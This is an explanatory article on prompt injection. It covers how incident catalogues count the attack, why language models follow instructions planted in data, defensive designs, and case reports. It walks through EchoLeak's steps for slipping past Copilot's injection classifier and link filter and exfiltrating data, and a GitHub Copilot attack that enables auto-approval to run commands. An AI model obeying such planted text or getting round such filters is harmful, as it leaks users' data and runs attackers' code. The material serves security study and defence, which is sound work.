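# Prompt injection: its share of AI incidents and why risk frameworks struggle to classify it

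## What prompt injection is and what it means to count it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in response to text. The attacker uses input text to make the model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. Typically, the attacker puts an instruction in material the application should only read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows the instruction.

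Published estimates of prompt injection's share of AI incidents run from a few percent to most of the total, and one catalogue can yield both a high figure and a low one. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports about AI agents and found an instruction from an untrusted source at the root of 41% of the incidents, but prompt injection accounted for only 2 of the 72 that caused harm in the wild. The first figure is much higher because the catalogue also includes attacks that researchers staged on real products, and prompt injection is common among those.

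### The name and its variants

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a response to examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage was itself an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. Developers were building services by joining a fixed instruction and a user's text into one string. This reminded Willison of SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs,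 because a model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text.

The flaw was known before it was called prompt injection. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022.

In direct injection, the person using the application types the malicious text. In indirect injection, a third party plants it in content that the application later reads. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, emails and support tickets as carriers. The target of direct injection is usually the company that runs the application. In one scenario from *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a customer tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines and query private data. Indirect injection often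 harms the user, who may never see the malicious text because the model can read text that is hidden from people. In another of the guide's scenarios, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden instructions on the page make the model insert an image link that sends the private conversation to an outside address.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to disregard its safety rules, for example by coaxing it into giving advice that its maker trained it to refuse. Sources disagree on how it relates to prompt injection. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01* used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. The 2025 version makes it one form of prompt injection, while IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls the two distinct techniques that attackers can combine. There is good reason to separate them, because prompt injection need not break any safety rule. An email that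 tricks an assistant into forwarding a file, for example, makes it do an ordinary task for the wrong person. Anyone who counts by the 2025 OWASP wording, however, will include jailbreaks and get a higher total.

OWASP's definition also covers accidents. The 2025 guide describes a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose AI-written applications, and an applicant who unknowingly triggers it by using an LLM to polish a résumé. The 2026 definition still covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. From here on, "prompt injection" means only the deliberate attack.

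### The parts of an application

An LLM-integrated application gathers text from several sources, passes it to a model and uses the output. The developer writes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions about its role and limits. The user's input comes next. Many applications add retrieved content, such as search results, emails or passages from a document store. Some also give the model tools, which are functions it can call to search a mailbox, send a message or run a command. The model produces either text, which the application displays or stores, or a request to use a tool.

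Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The application sends the model a system prompt, the worker's request and the text of twenty messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find recent invoices and send them to an outside address. If the assistant can only write summaries, the worst result is probably a distorted summary or a bad link. If it can search the mailbox and send mail, the same message can cause it to leak the company's invoices. The severity of an injection depends heavily on what the developer connected to the model.

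An agent is an application in which the model repeatedly chooses a tool, calls it and uses the result to decide what to do next. Each result brings in outside text where an attacker can leave an instruction. Agents may also keep a memory between sessions, pass work to other agents, or load tools from other publishers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

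Prompt injection is harder to record when the target is an agent. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They point out that an event in a simpler AI system may involve a single input and output, whereas an agent incident unfolds over a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. An instruction that an agent saves to memory may take effect long after it arrived, so whoever writes the report may see a deletion or leak but never find the text that caused it.

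### What counts as an incident

The email assistant has a vulnerability as soon as it can both read strangers' mail and send files, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An attempt occurs when a message with an injected instruction arrives, even if the model ignores it. In a demonstrated attack, researchers send such a message to the real product, usually on their own accounts, and show that the assistant sends out the invoices, but no victim is documented. In a near miss, a real outsider's message gets the assistant to prepare the email, but the worker refuses to approve it. Realized harm occurs when a real party suffers a consequence, here the loss of the invoices.

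Official and academic definitions of "incident" cut this sequence at different points. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires harm. In its definition, as Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set it out, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

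- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", so a demonstrated attack without a victim is at most a hazard. Even a successful data theft takes some interpretation to count as an incident. The list of harms does not include loss of confidential information, so a leak has to qualify as a breach of protected rights or as harm to property.

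Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set an earlier threshold, counting near misses as well as harm events as incidents. They note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Their sequence starts with a hazard, a condition inside the system. Exposure to the outside world turns the hazard into a situation, which can then lead to a near miss or a harm event. The sequence fits prompt injection only by extension, since they deal with safety and rights incidents and leave out cases where an outsider compromises the AI system. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety work, which protects people from the system, from security work, which protects the system from attackers. Prompt injection involves both, because an outsider subverts the assistant and the assistant then harms its own user.

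Security organisations mostly keep track of weaknesses and techniques, and their schemes do not wait for a victim:

- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability its own identifier, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
- Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts the underlying mistakes into types, of which SQL injection is one.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10.
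- MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, to help defenders describe and anticipate them.
- The OWASP LLM Top 10 ranks the main security risks of LLM applications, to help organisations decide where to put their defensive effort.

The word "incident" turns up here too, with a looser meaning. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the OWASP ranking with 6,639 labelled "incidents". Of these, 6,297 came from CVE and two other vulnerability databases, where a record may describe a flaw that nobody ever exploited. Wang and colleagues use a narrower rule than that. They require an agent to have taken an action through a tool, and the action must have caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim, but they accept demonstrations on shipped products. Applied to the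 email assistant, the four meanings give different answers:

| Event | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Wei and Heim | Wang and colleagues | Lambros and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexploited vulnerability | Hazard at most | No | No | Yes, if a database lists it |
| Demonstrated attack | Hazard at most | Arguable | Yes | Yes, if a database lists it |
| Near miss | Hazard | Yes | No, if the harmful action never ran | Only if a database lists it |
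| Realized harm | Yes, if it fits a listed harm | Yes | Yes | Only if a database lists it |

### From exposures to reported incidents

For events with real victims, a simple product links what happens in the world to what reaches a catalogue:

**reported incidents = exposures × attempts per exposure × success rate × share of successes that do harm × share reported**

An exposure occurs each time an application reads text that an attacker could have written. The second term is the average number of injection attempts per exposure, and the success rate is the share of those attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Some successful attacks harm nobody, such as when a prankster makes a chatbot say something silly. Only some of the harmful ones become public.

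In an invented example, a billion exposures with one attempt per 100,000 produce 10,000 attempts. If 1% of those succeed, one success in ten does harm, and one harmful event in five becomes public, the catalogue gains two incidents. It also gains two if attackers make a tenth as many attempts and succeed ten times as often. A reader therefore can't tell from the count alone whether there were many attempts against strong defences or few against weak ones. Errors in the terms also multiply, so if three terms are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the product may be off by a factor of a thousand.

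Different terms need different evidence. Scans of web pages and email can help estimate attempts, and controlled experiments measure a success rate, though only for attacks the experimenters chose. That rate can't simply be applied to the estimated attempts, because real attackers may use cruder methods than researchers or give up on products that resist them. The last term depends on how a catalogue finds its cases. The OECD's monitor draws on news outlets, so it will miss a theft that a company keeps out of the news, and *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the events the monitor finds are probably only a subset of the total.

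Attacks demonstrated by researchers enter the record differently from attacks on real victims. Researchers choose the product, repeat the attempt until it works, and have good reason to publish. The number of demonstrations depends on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities and how many products are vulnerable, so it can grow even when there are no victims. A catalogue that includes demonstrations adds them to its count of real attacks.

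Sources disagree about why the public record contains so little prompt injection, and their explanations concern different factors in the product. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners ranked it first in OWASP's 2026 list, although raw incident counts would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which amounts to a low success rate. Pustozerova and colleagues attribute the low count to a shortage of attempts, because attackers have overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen credentials, to sophisticated attacks on AI models. The studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. Both explanations may be partly right, but if defences are holding the number down, a new technique that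 defeats them could raise it quickly, whereas if attackers are using other methods, the number should rise once injection becomes more profitable than phishing.

A share also depends on the number of other incidents, which is another unknown. In the catalogue of Wang and colleagues, incidents with an attacker of any kind rose from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents without one, such as an agent deleting the wrong database, rose from 13 to 77. The share of incidents with an attacker therefore fell from 79% to 43%, even though their number rose.

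The choice of which records to count in the total has a similar effect. Lambros and Wilson's labelling models placed 2,394 of the 6,639 records, including cases of faulty facial recognition and biased hiring tools, outside the OWASP categories. Leaving those records out would raise every category's share by more than half without changing the number of attacks.

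## Theory: why language models follow instructions found in data

Prompt injection can work because an application gives a language model its instructions and the data it should process in the same form. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed and limit the damage if it does, but nobody has found a way to make a model reliably ignore instructions in the data.

### One sequence of tokens

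A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. It takes a sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent builds the model's input. The application keeps a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person's request, "assistant" for the model's earlier output and "tool" for the results of tool calls. It converts the whole list into a single string each time it queries the model. After each tool call, it adds the result to the list and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

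The developer may set rules and the user may assign tasks, but a stranger who writes an email should have no say in what the agent does. The model, however, processes all their tokens through the same calculation, and any token can change the probability of what comes next. A processor can stop an ordinary program from overwriting the operating system's memory, but a language model has no such barrier between the words of an email and the choice of a tool. The developer can't simply cut off the email's influence either, because an agent asked to summarize the email has to use what it says.

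### Role markers and the instruction hierarchy

When an application converts its list of messages into a string, it puts special tokens around each message to mark its role. These tokens are input like the rest of the string, and they matter because developers train models to respond differently to text depending on which tokens surround it.

The training usually aims at an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction prevails when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, rank the roles from system (the model's provider) through developer and user down to tool. Their rule starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, then:

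**Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁**

The assistant should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule permits following some planted instructions. If a user asks for a summary and a tool result contains a planted instruction to send a file somewhere, the assistant can do both. The two requests don't conflict unless a higher-ranked message forbids following instructions in tool results.

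Guo and colleagues taught GPT-5-Mini the rule using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more probable. A second model kept rewriting low-ranked messages to find ones that led GPT-5-Mini to break the rule, and a short program graded each response. Robustness against human attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the trained model still failed on nearly 12% of prompts. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect because the replies in most recorded conversations obey system and user messages.

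*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes failures in which a model misidentifies an instruction, resolves a conflict between instructions wrongly, or resolves the conflict correctly but still produces the wrong output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found evidence that models often misidentify where text comes from. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity which marker enclosed a passage. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only how the markers affected that activity.

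They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With the correct markers, the probe put the average probability that this text was reasoning at 85%. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text. The style of the text outweighed the markers, which matters because an attacker can easily imitate a style but cannot change the markers. This case study used one open model, but tests on others gave similar results, and attacks on agents succeeded more often when the probe measured more confusion.

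Training can also teach a model to refuse familiar attacks without teaching it to tell sources apart. Ye and colleagues call this memorisation, and it gives little protection against attacks with new wording. Even a model that resists most new attacks is vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

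### A planted sentence in an inbox

Suppose a stranger sends a message to the office worker with the email assistant. In the message, the stranger has planted an instruction for the assistant to email the date of the staff picnic to an outside address.

1. The worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application sends the model the system prompt, a description of the available tools and the request.
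2. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, and the application runs the search.
3. The search returns twenty messages, including the stranger's. The application adds them to the list under the "tool" role and sends the whole string to the model.
4. The model calculates what comes next. A summary may still be the most probable continuation, but the planted sentence has raised the probability of a request to send an email. This time the output is such a request, complete with the outside address and the picnic date, which appears in another of the messages.
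5. The application checks that the request has the right format and that the worker's account may send mail. It passes both checks, so the application sends the email, and the date leaves the company.
6. The application adds a confirmation to the list and queries the model again. The model now writes the summary, and the worker sees an ordinary answer.

The search tool, the mail server and the format check all worked as intended. The account had permission to send mail, but the worker had not asked for this email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

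Removing the assistant's ability to send email would not necessarily prevent the leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises email and can also open web pages. A planted instruction makes it open a page on the attacker's site with the user's account number in the web address. The attacker's server then receives the number in an ordinary page request.

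In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first full account of indirect injection. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed that text hidden from visitors to a web page could steer the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine when it read the page. It compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because the text could determine which functions the application called.

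### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by joining a fixed command, written in the database language SQL, to a name that the customer types:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker exploits the same weakness by typing text that the database will accept as a command at that point. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately:

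```
execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

The database first analyses the command, with the question mark in place of the name, and determines which operations to perform. It then fills in the name and uses it only as a value to compare with the entries in the table. O'Brien now works, as does any other text, because the value cannot change operations that the database has already determined.

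A prompt has no equivalent of that first step. A developer can put an email between tags or in a field called "data", but the model's task is not fixed before the email is processed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, training and tags are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

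Ordinary language makes the problem harder because whether a sentence is an instruction can depend on what the user wants. SQL has a formal grammar, so a program can determine exactly which parts of a query are commands. But an assistant should report "Please reply by Friday" as a fact if it is summarising an email, and act on it if the user has asked it to handle the correspondence.

Models often treat text as data when the prompt presents it that way. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of direct injection against commercial products. In a pilot study, known attacks partly succeeded on only two of ten applications. Some of the others presented the user's text to the model as material to analyse, or forced input and output into a fixed format. The team then designed attacks that separated the injected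 text from its surroundings so that the model would treat it as a new question, and 31 of 36 applications were susceptible. These prompt designs therefore protect less reliably than a parameterised database query, which keeps input separate from commands however the input is worded.

### The confused deputy

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, recommends a different comparison, the "confused deputy". This is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. For example, a printing service might be able to read every file on a company's server. If an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service does so. The usual remedy is for the service to check that the employee is allowed to read the file before opening it.

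The email assistant is a deputy in this sense because it can read the mailbox and send mail, which a stranger cannot do. The printing service's remedy is hard to apply because a tool request from the model, such as a request to send an email, carries no reliable record of whose words caused it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a cure. They should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

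He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. The email assistant would lose its tools as soon as it opened a stranger's message. According to the news site The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### The combination that makes injection damaging

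*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. It can send data out by something as simple as loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

In many cases that Willison collected, the company fixed the product by closing the outward channel. The model could still follow a planted instruction, but it could no longer send the data out. This fix protects users of a finished product but does less for people who assemble their own agents from different publishers' tools, because a newly added tool may open another channel.

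Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it changes things or communicates externally. Meta's last condition is broader than Willison's, so the rule covers unwanted actions as well as theft. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, but it would then miss a new customer's enquiry. It could work without access to the real inbox, but it would then be of little use for managing mail. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft, though checking takes the user's time.

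Even an agent with only two of the properties can do harm. OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel said in June 2026 that researchers had already shown such attacks (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). For example, an agent that reads web pages and posts to a public account could spread an attacker's message without holding any secrets. Meta itself warns that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it, and that the rule does not prevent milder effects such as a false statement in a summary.

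### Defences that restrict data and permissions

Developers can also design an agent to limit the harm done when its model follows injected instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

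| Design | Restriction | What an injection can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request | The agent cannot summarise or use what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned email | The agent cannot adapt its plan to what it reads |
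| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document | The task must divide into small, separate questions |
| Dual LLM | One model has the tools, and another reads the untrusted text and passes results on under placeholder names | Falsify a result | The model with the tools cannot react to text it never reads |
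| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Falsify the data that the program handles | The program must anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Act through retrieved text | The answer cannot draw on details of the request |

Costa and colleagues take a more flexible approach in FIDES, an experimental agent from Microsoft, by labeling data. The application marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. Any untrusted item makes the whole sequence containing it untrusted, and a conventional program then blocks consequential tool calls. In the picnic example, the assistant could no longer email an outside address after the stranger's message arrived.

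Such labels, if applied strictly, would disable an agent whenever it read its mail. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results under placeholder names, outside the text that the main model processes. A second model without tools can read them, but it must answer in a fixed format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. With the policy checks switched off, its extra machinery reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many such methods slow an agent down substantially.

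How much functionality a developer gives up depends on the task. "Send today's schedule to my boss" requires the same steps whatever the calendar contains, so an agent can plan them in advance. It can't do that for an open-ended task like "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because it must read the list, which might contain an attack, to know what to do. Costa and colleagues show that an agent that only passes placeholders around can handle the first type of task but not the second.

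Dongol used a proof-checking program to analyze an agent that follows a plan made in advance, with a monitor that approves or denies each tool call. The proof compares this agent with an imaginary one whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the real agent leaks nothing that the imaginary one would not. The theorem holds for injections that make one tool call at a time, on a schedule that does not depend on the user's secrets. It does not rule out unwanted actions other than leaks.

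If the tools are withdrawn even slightly late, an injected call can get through first. Dongol notes that withdrawing them also has a drawback, since an assistant that can no longer send mail cannot answer the message it has just read. A monitor that denied every call would pass the security test perfectly, but the assistant could not use its tools for any task.

Asking the user for approval preserves more function, but attackers can exploit an approval that isn't tied to a specific message. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the monitor then permits the next email, whatever it says. An injected call can use up that permission to send private data before the real reply goes out. Tying the approval to the exact text prevents this, although an observer who measures the timing precisely may still learn something from it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that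 people tire of confirmations and start to approve them automatically.

### Carrying older exploits through the model

Injected text can also do damage after it leaves the model. In cross-site scripting, an old type of attack, a website displays an attacker's text without first making it harmless, and another visitor's browser runs it as a script. If a chatbot's web page displays the model's output this way, an attacker can use an injection to make the model produce the script. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a real case in the web interface of the chatbot DeepSeek, where such a script could read the data that keeps a user logged in.

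They identify eight such routes, five of them with documented examples. In most, the attacker uses the model to reach a flaw that already existed elsewhere in the application, and the usual fix for that flaw still works. For example, if a website converts model output to plain text before displaying it, a script in that output won't run, even if the attacker controls what the model writes.

Prompt injection can lead to a form of SQL injection that parameterised queries do not prevent. Some chatbots let the model write whole database commands from a user's plain-English request. A parameterised query protects a fixed command from a malicious value, but here the attacker influences the command itself, so the developer has to limit what the chatbot's database account can read or change.

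### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for many attacks. They propose "promptware", meaning malicious software in the form of prompts, and adapt the "kill chain", a standard way of dividing a cyberattack into stages:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the model's input through prompt injection.
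2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model to do things it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected prompt makes the model look for useful files, tools and permissions.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive in the application's memory or in a document that it will read again.
5. **Command and control:** the application repeatedly fetches new instructions from the attacker.
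6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker steals data, moves money or runs code.

Attackers can skip stages. The picnic email needs only the first and last. Morris II, an email worm that researchers demonstrated in 2024, also stored its instructions in an assistant's mail database and copied them into outgoing messages.

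Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 attacks on real products, many of them demonstrations, from February 2023 to January 2026. They counted at least four stages in none of the three attacks from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that. Those counts add up to 22, but the total is 21 in the paper's abstract and 15 in its introduction. No attack had more than five stages, and only two maintained command and control through prompts alone.

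The trend is weaker evidence that attacks have evolved than it looks. The researchers selected prominent cases, and only three are from 2023. They score one of these, a paper by Greshake and colleagues, at three stages, without persistence, command and control or lateral movement. But the paper already described injections that survive between sessions, fetch new instructions from an attacker's server and spread by email like worms. The lower score may reflect only the attacks that Greshake and colleagues carried out on Bing and similar products. If so, researchers have since extended known ideas to more products, which is a smaller change than a new kind of attack.

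The stages are more useful for separating events that would otherwise share a single label. An attack that enters through an email, persists in memory and ends in theft could appear in a catalogue as prompt injection, memory poisoning or a data breach. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has four stages in this scheme, so its label depends on which stage a cataloguer treats as decisive.

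### Whether this is ordinary injection in a new place

Some security specialists see little new in prompt injection. As in SQL injection, an attacker's input reaches a component that acts on it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in an existing class that combines instruction injection with confused-deputy attacks. The strongest defences, such as minimal permissions and control over the flow of data, are also old. The parameterised query has a partial counterpart in the plan-then-execute design, where the agent commits to its actions before untrusted text arrives.

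One way to test this view is to repair every conventional flaw in an application and see whether the attack still works. The script in the DeepSeek example stops working once the website displays the model's output safely, so the view is largely right in that case. The picnic email still goes out, because there was no conventional flaw to repair. Setting the agent's plan in advance would stop that email, but the agent could no longer do tasks that require it to decide what to do from what it reads. The summary would also remain exposed, because a planted sentence could still change how the model summarises every other message. Parameterised database queries avoid this problem because a malicious value cannot alter how the database processes it.

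Parameterising a query removes that SQL injection flaw permanently, but closing an outward channel blocks only one use of a weakness that remains in the model, and the next tool a company connects may expose that weakness again. David C notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software, this time without an equally complete repair.

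## Case reports: four attacks from injected text to public record

The staff picnic email is an invented example, but researchers have carried out similar attacks on widely used products. Four cases show how differently such attacks enter the public record. Two have CVE numbers and no known victim. In the third, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000, and incident databases list the event. In the fourth, three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their coding agents but reportedly issued no CVE or public advisory.

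### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's private data to an outsider. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but it may retrieve emails they send to employees.

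The attack, which the researchers named EchoLeak, had to get past several defences. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how they did it:

1. **Getting in.** Microsoft screened text with a classifier that was supposed to recognise prompt injection. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through.
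2. **Being retrieved.** The email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it. The researchers therefore made it long and gave it sections on many ordinary workplace topics, so that a question about any of them might bring it up.
3. **Choosing the data.** The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. **Getting past the output filter.** Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. A link would still have needed a click, so the researchers had the model write an image, which a browser loads automatically.
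5. **Getting out.** Copilot's web page could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The researchers also wrote in the email that nobody should refer to it, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

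Aim called this a "zero-click" attack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports about AI agents, points out that Copilot retrieved the email only during a session the employee had started. The employee had to ask Copilot something, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

The attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input at that moment, including the chat history and any documents and messages Copilot had retrieved. The data exposed would therefore have depended partly on the employee's question. Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, whereas Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions that organisations could label sensitive data or configure Copilot to ignore external email.

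Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, considered the response very slow. He told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that one reason was the time needed to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. On 11 June, Aim published its research and Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft's CVE entry, which appears in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), marks Copilot as a hosted service and gives no version number.

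Nobody has documented a victim. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with the issue "before our customers were impacted", and Aim knew of no affected customers either. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June. Microsoft runs the service and can look for attacks better than anyone else, but it did not explain in its statement how it had checked. Because the attack was designed to go unnoticed by the user, the evidence that nobody was harmed comes mainly from Microsoft's statement.

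Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle. They note in their timeline that nobody had found attackers using it, and they credit the private disclosure with preventing harm. The label makes sense if it refers to the product, because the researchers broke the Copilot that companies were using. Kumar and colleagues classify the event as demonstrated, not realized, because no customer harm was documented. A cataloguer who relied on the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper could easily record a data theft that never happened.

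EchoLeak may also have depended on the model that Copilot used at the time, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attack offline from public reports but could not reproduce the leak with any model they tried. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the injected request as an attack and refused it. Newer models may be better at resisting this email, or the reconstruction may have lacked some detail of the product. The failed reproduction casts little doubt on the original finding, because Microsoft confirmed the vulnerability and spent months fixing it.

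### GitHub Copilot and the developer's computer

EchoLeak could only leak data. In the summer of 2025, several researchers found that an injection could also run programs on a developer's computer through GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft-owned coding assistant largely separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In "agent mode", GitHub Copilot edits a project's files and, with the developer's permission, runs commands.

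Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, explains the attack. Copilot could write to files in a project without asking, and it saved the changes immediately. One of those files held settings for the code editor, VS Code, including an experimental option that turned off all requests for confirmation. An attacker could therefore proceed in three steps:

1. The attacker plants text in something that Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page, a bug report or the output of a tool.
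2. The text makes Copilot switch on the option in the settings file.
3. Copilot, which no longer has to ask, runs a command of the attacker's choice.

The researcher put the text in a source file because that was easiest to test. In the demonstration, when the developer used Copilot's chat with that file open, the computer's calculator appeared, a harmless sign that the attacker's command had run. The researcher also got Copilot to download malware and connect the computer to a server that could control it remotely. The method worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

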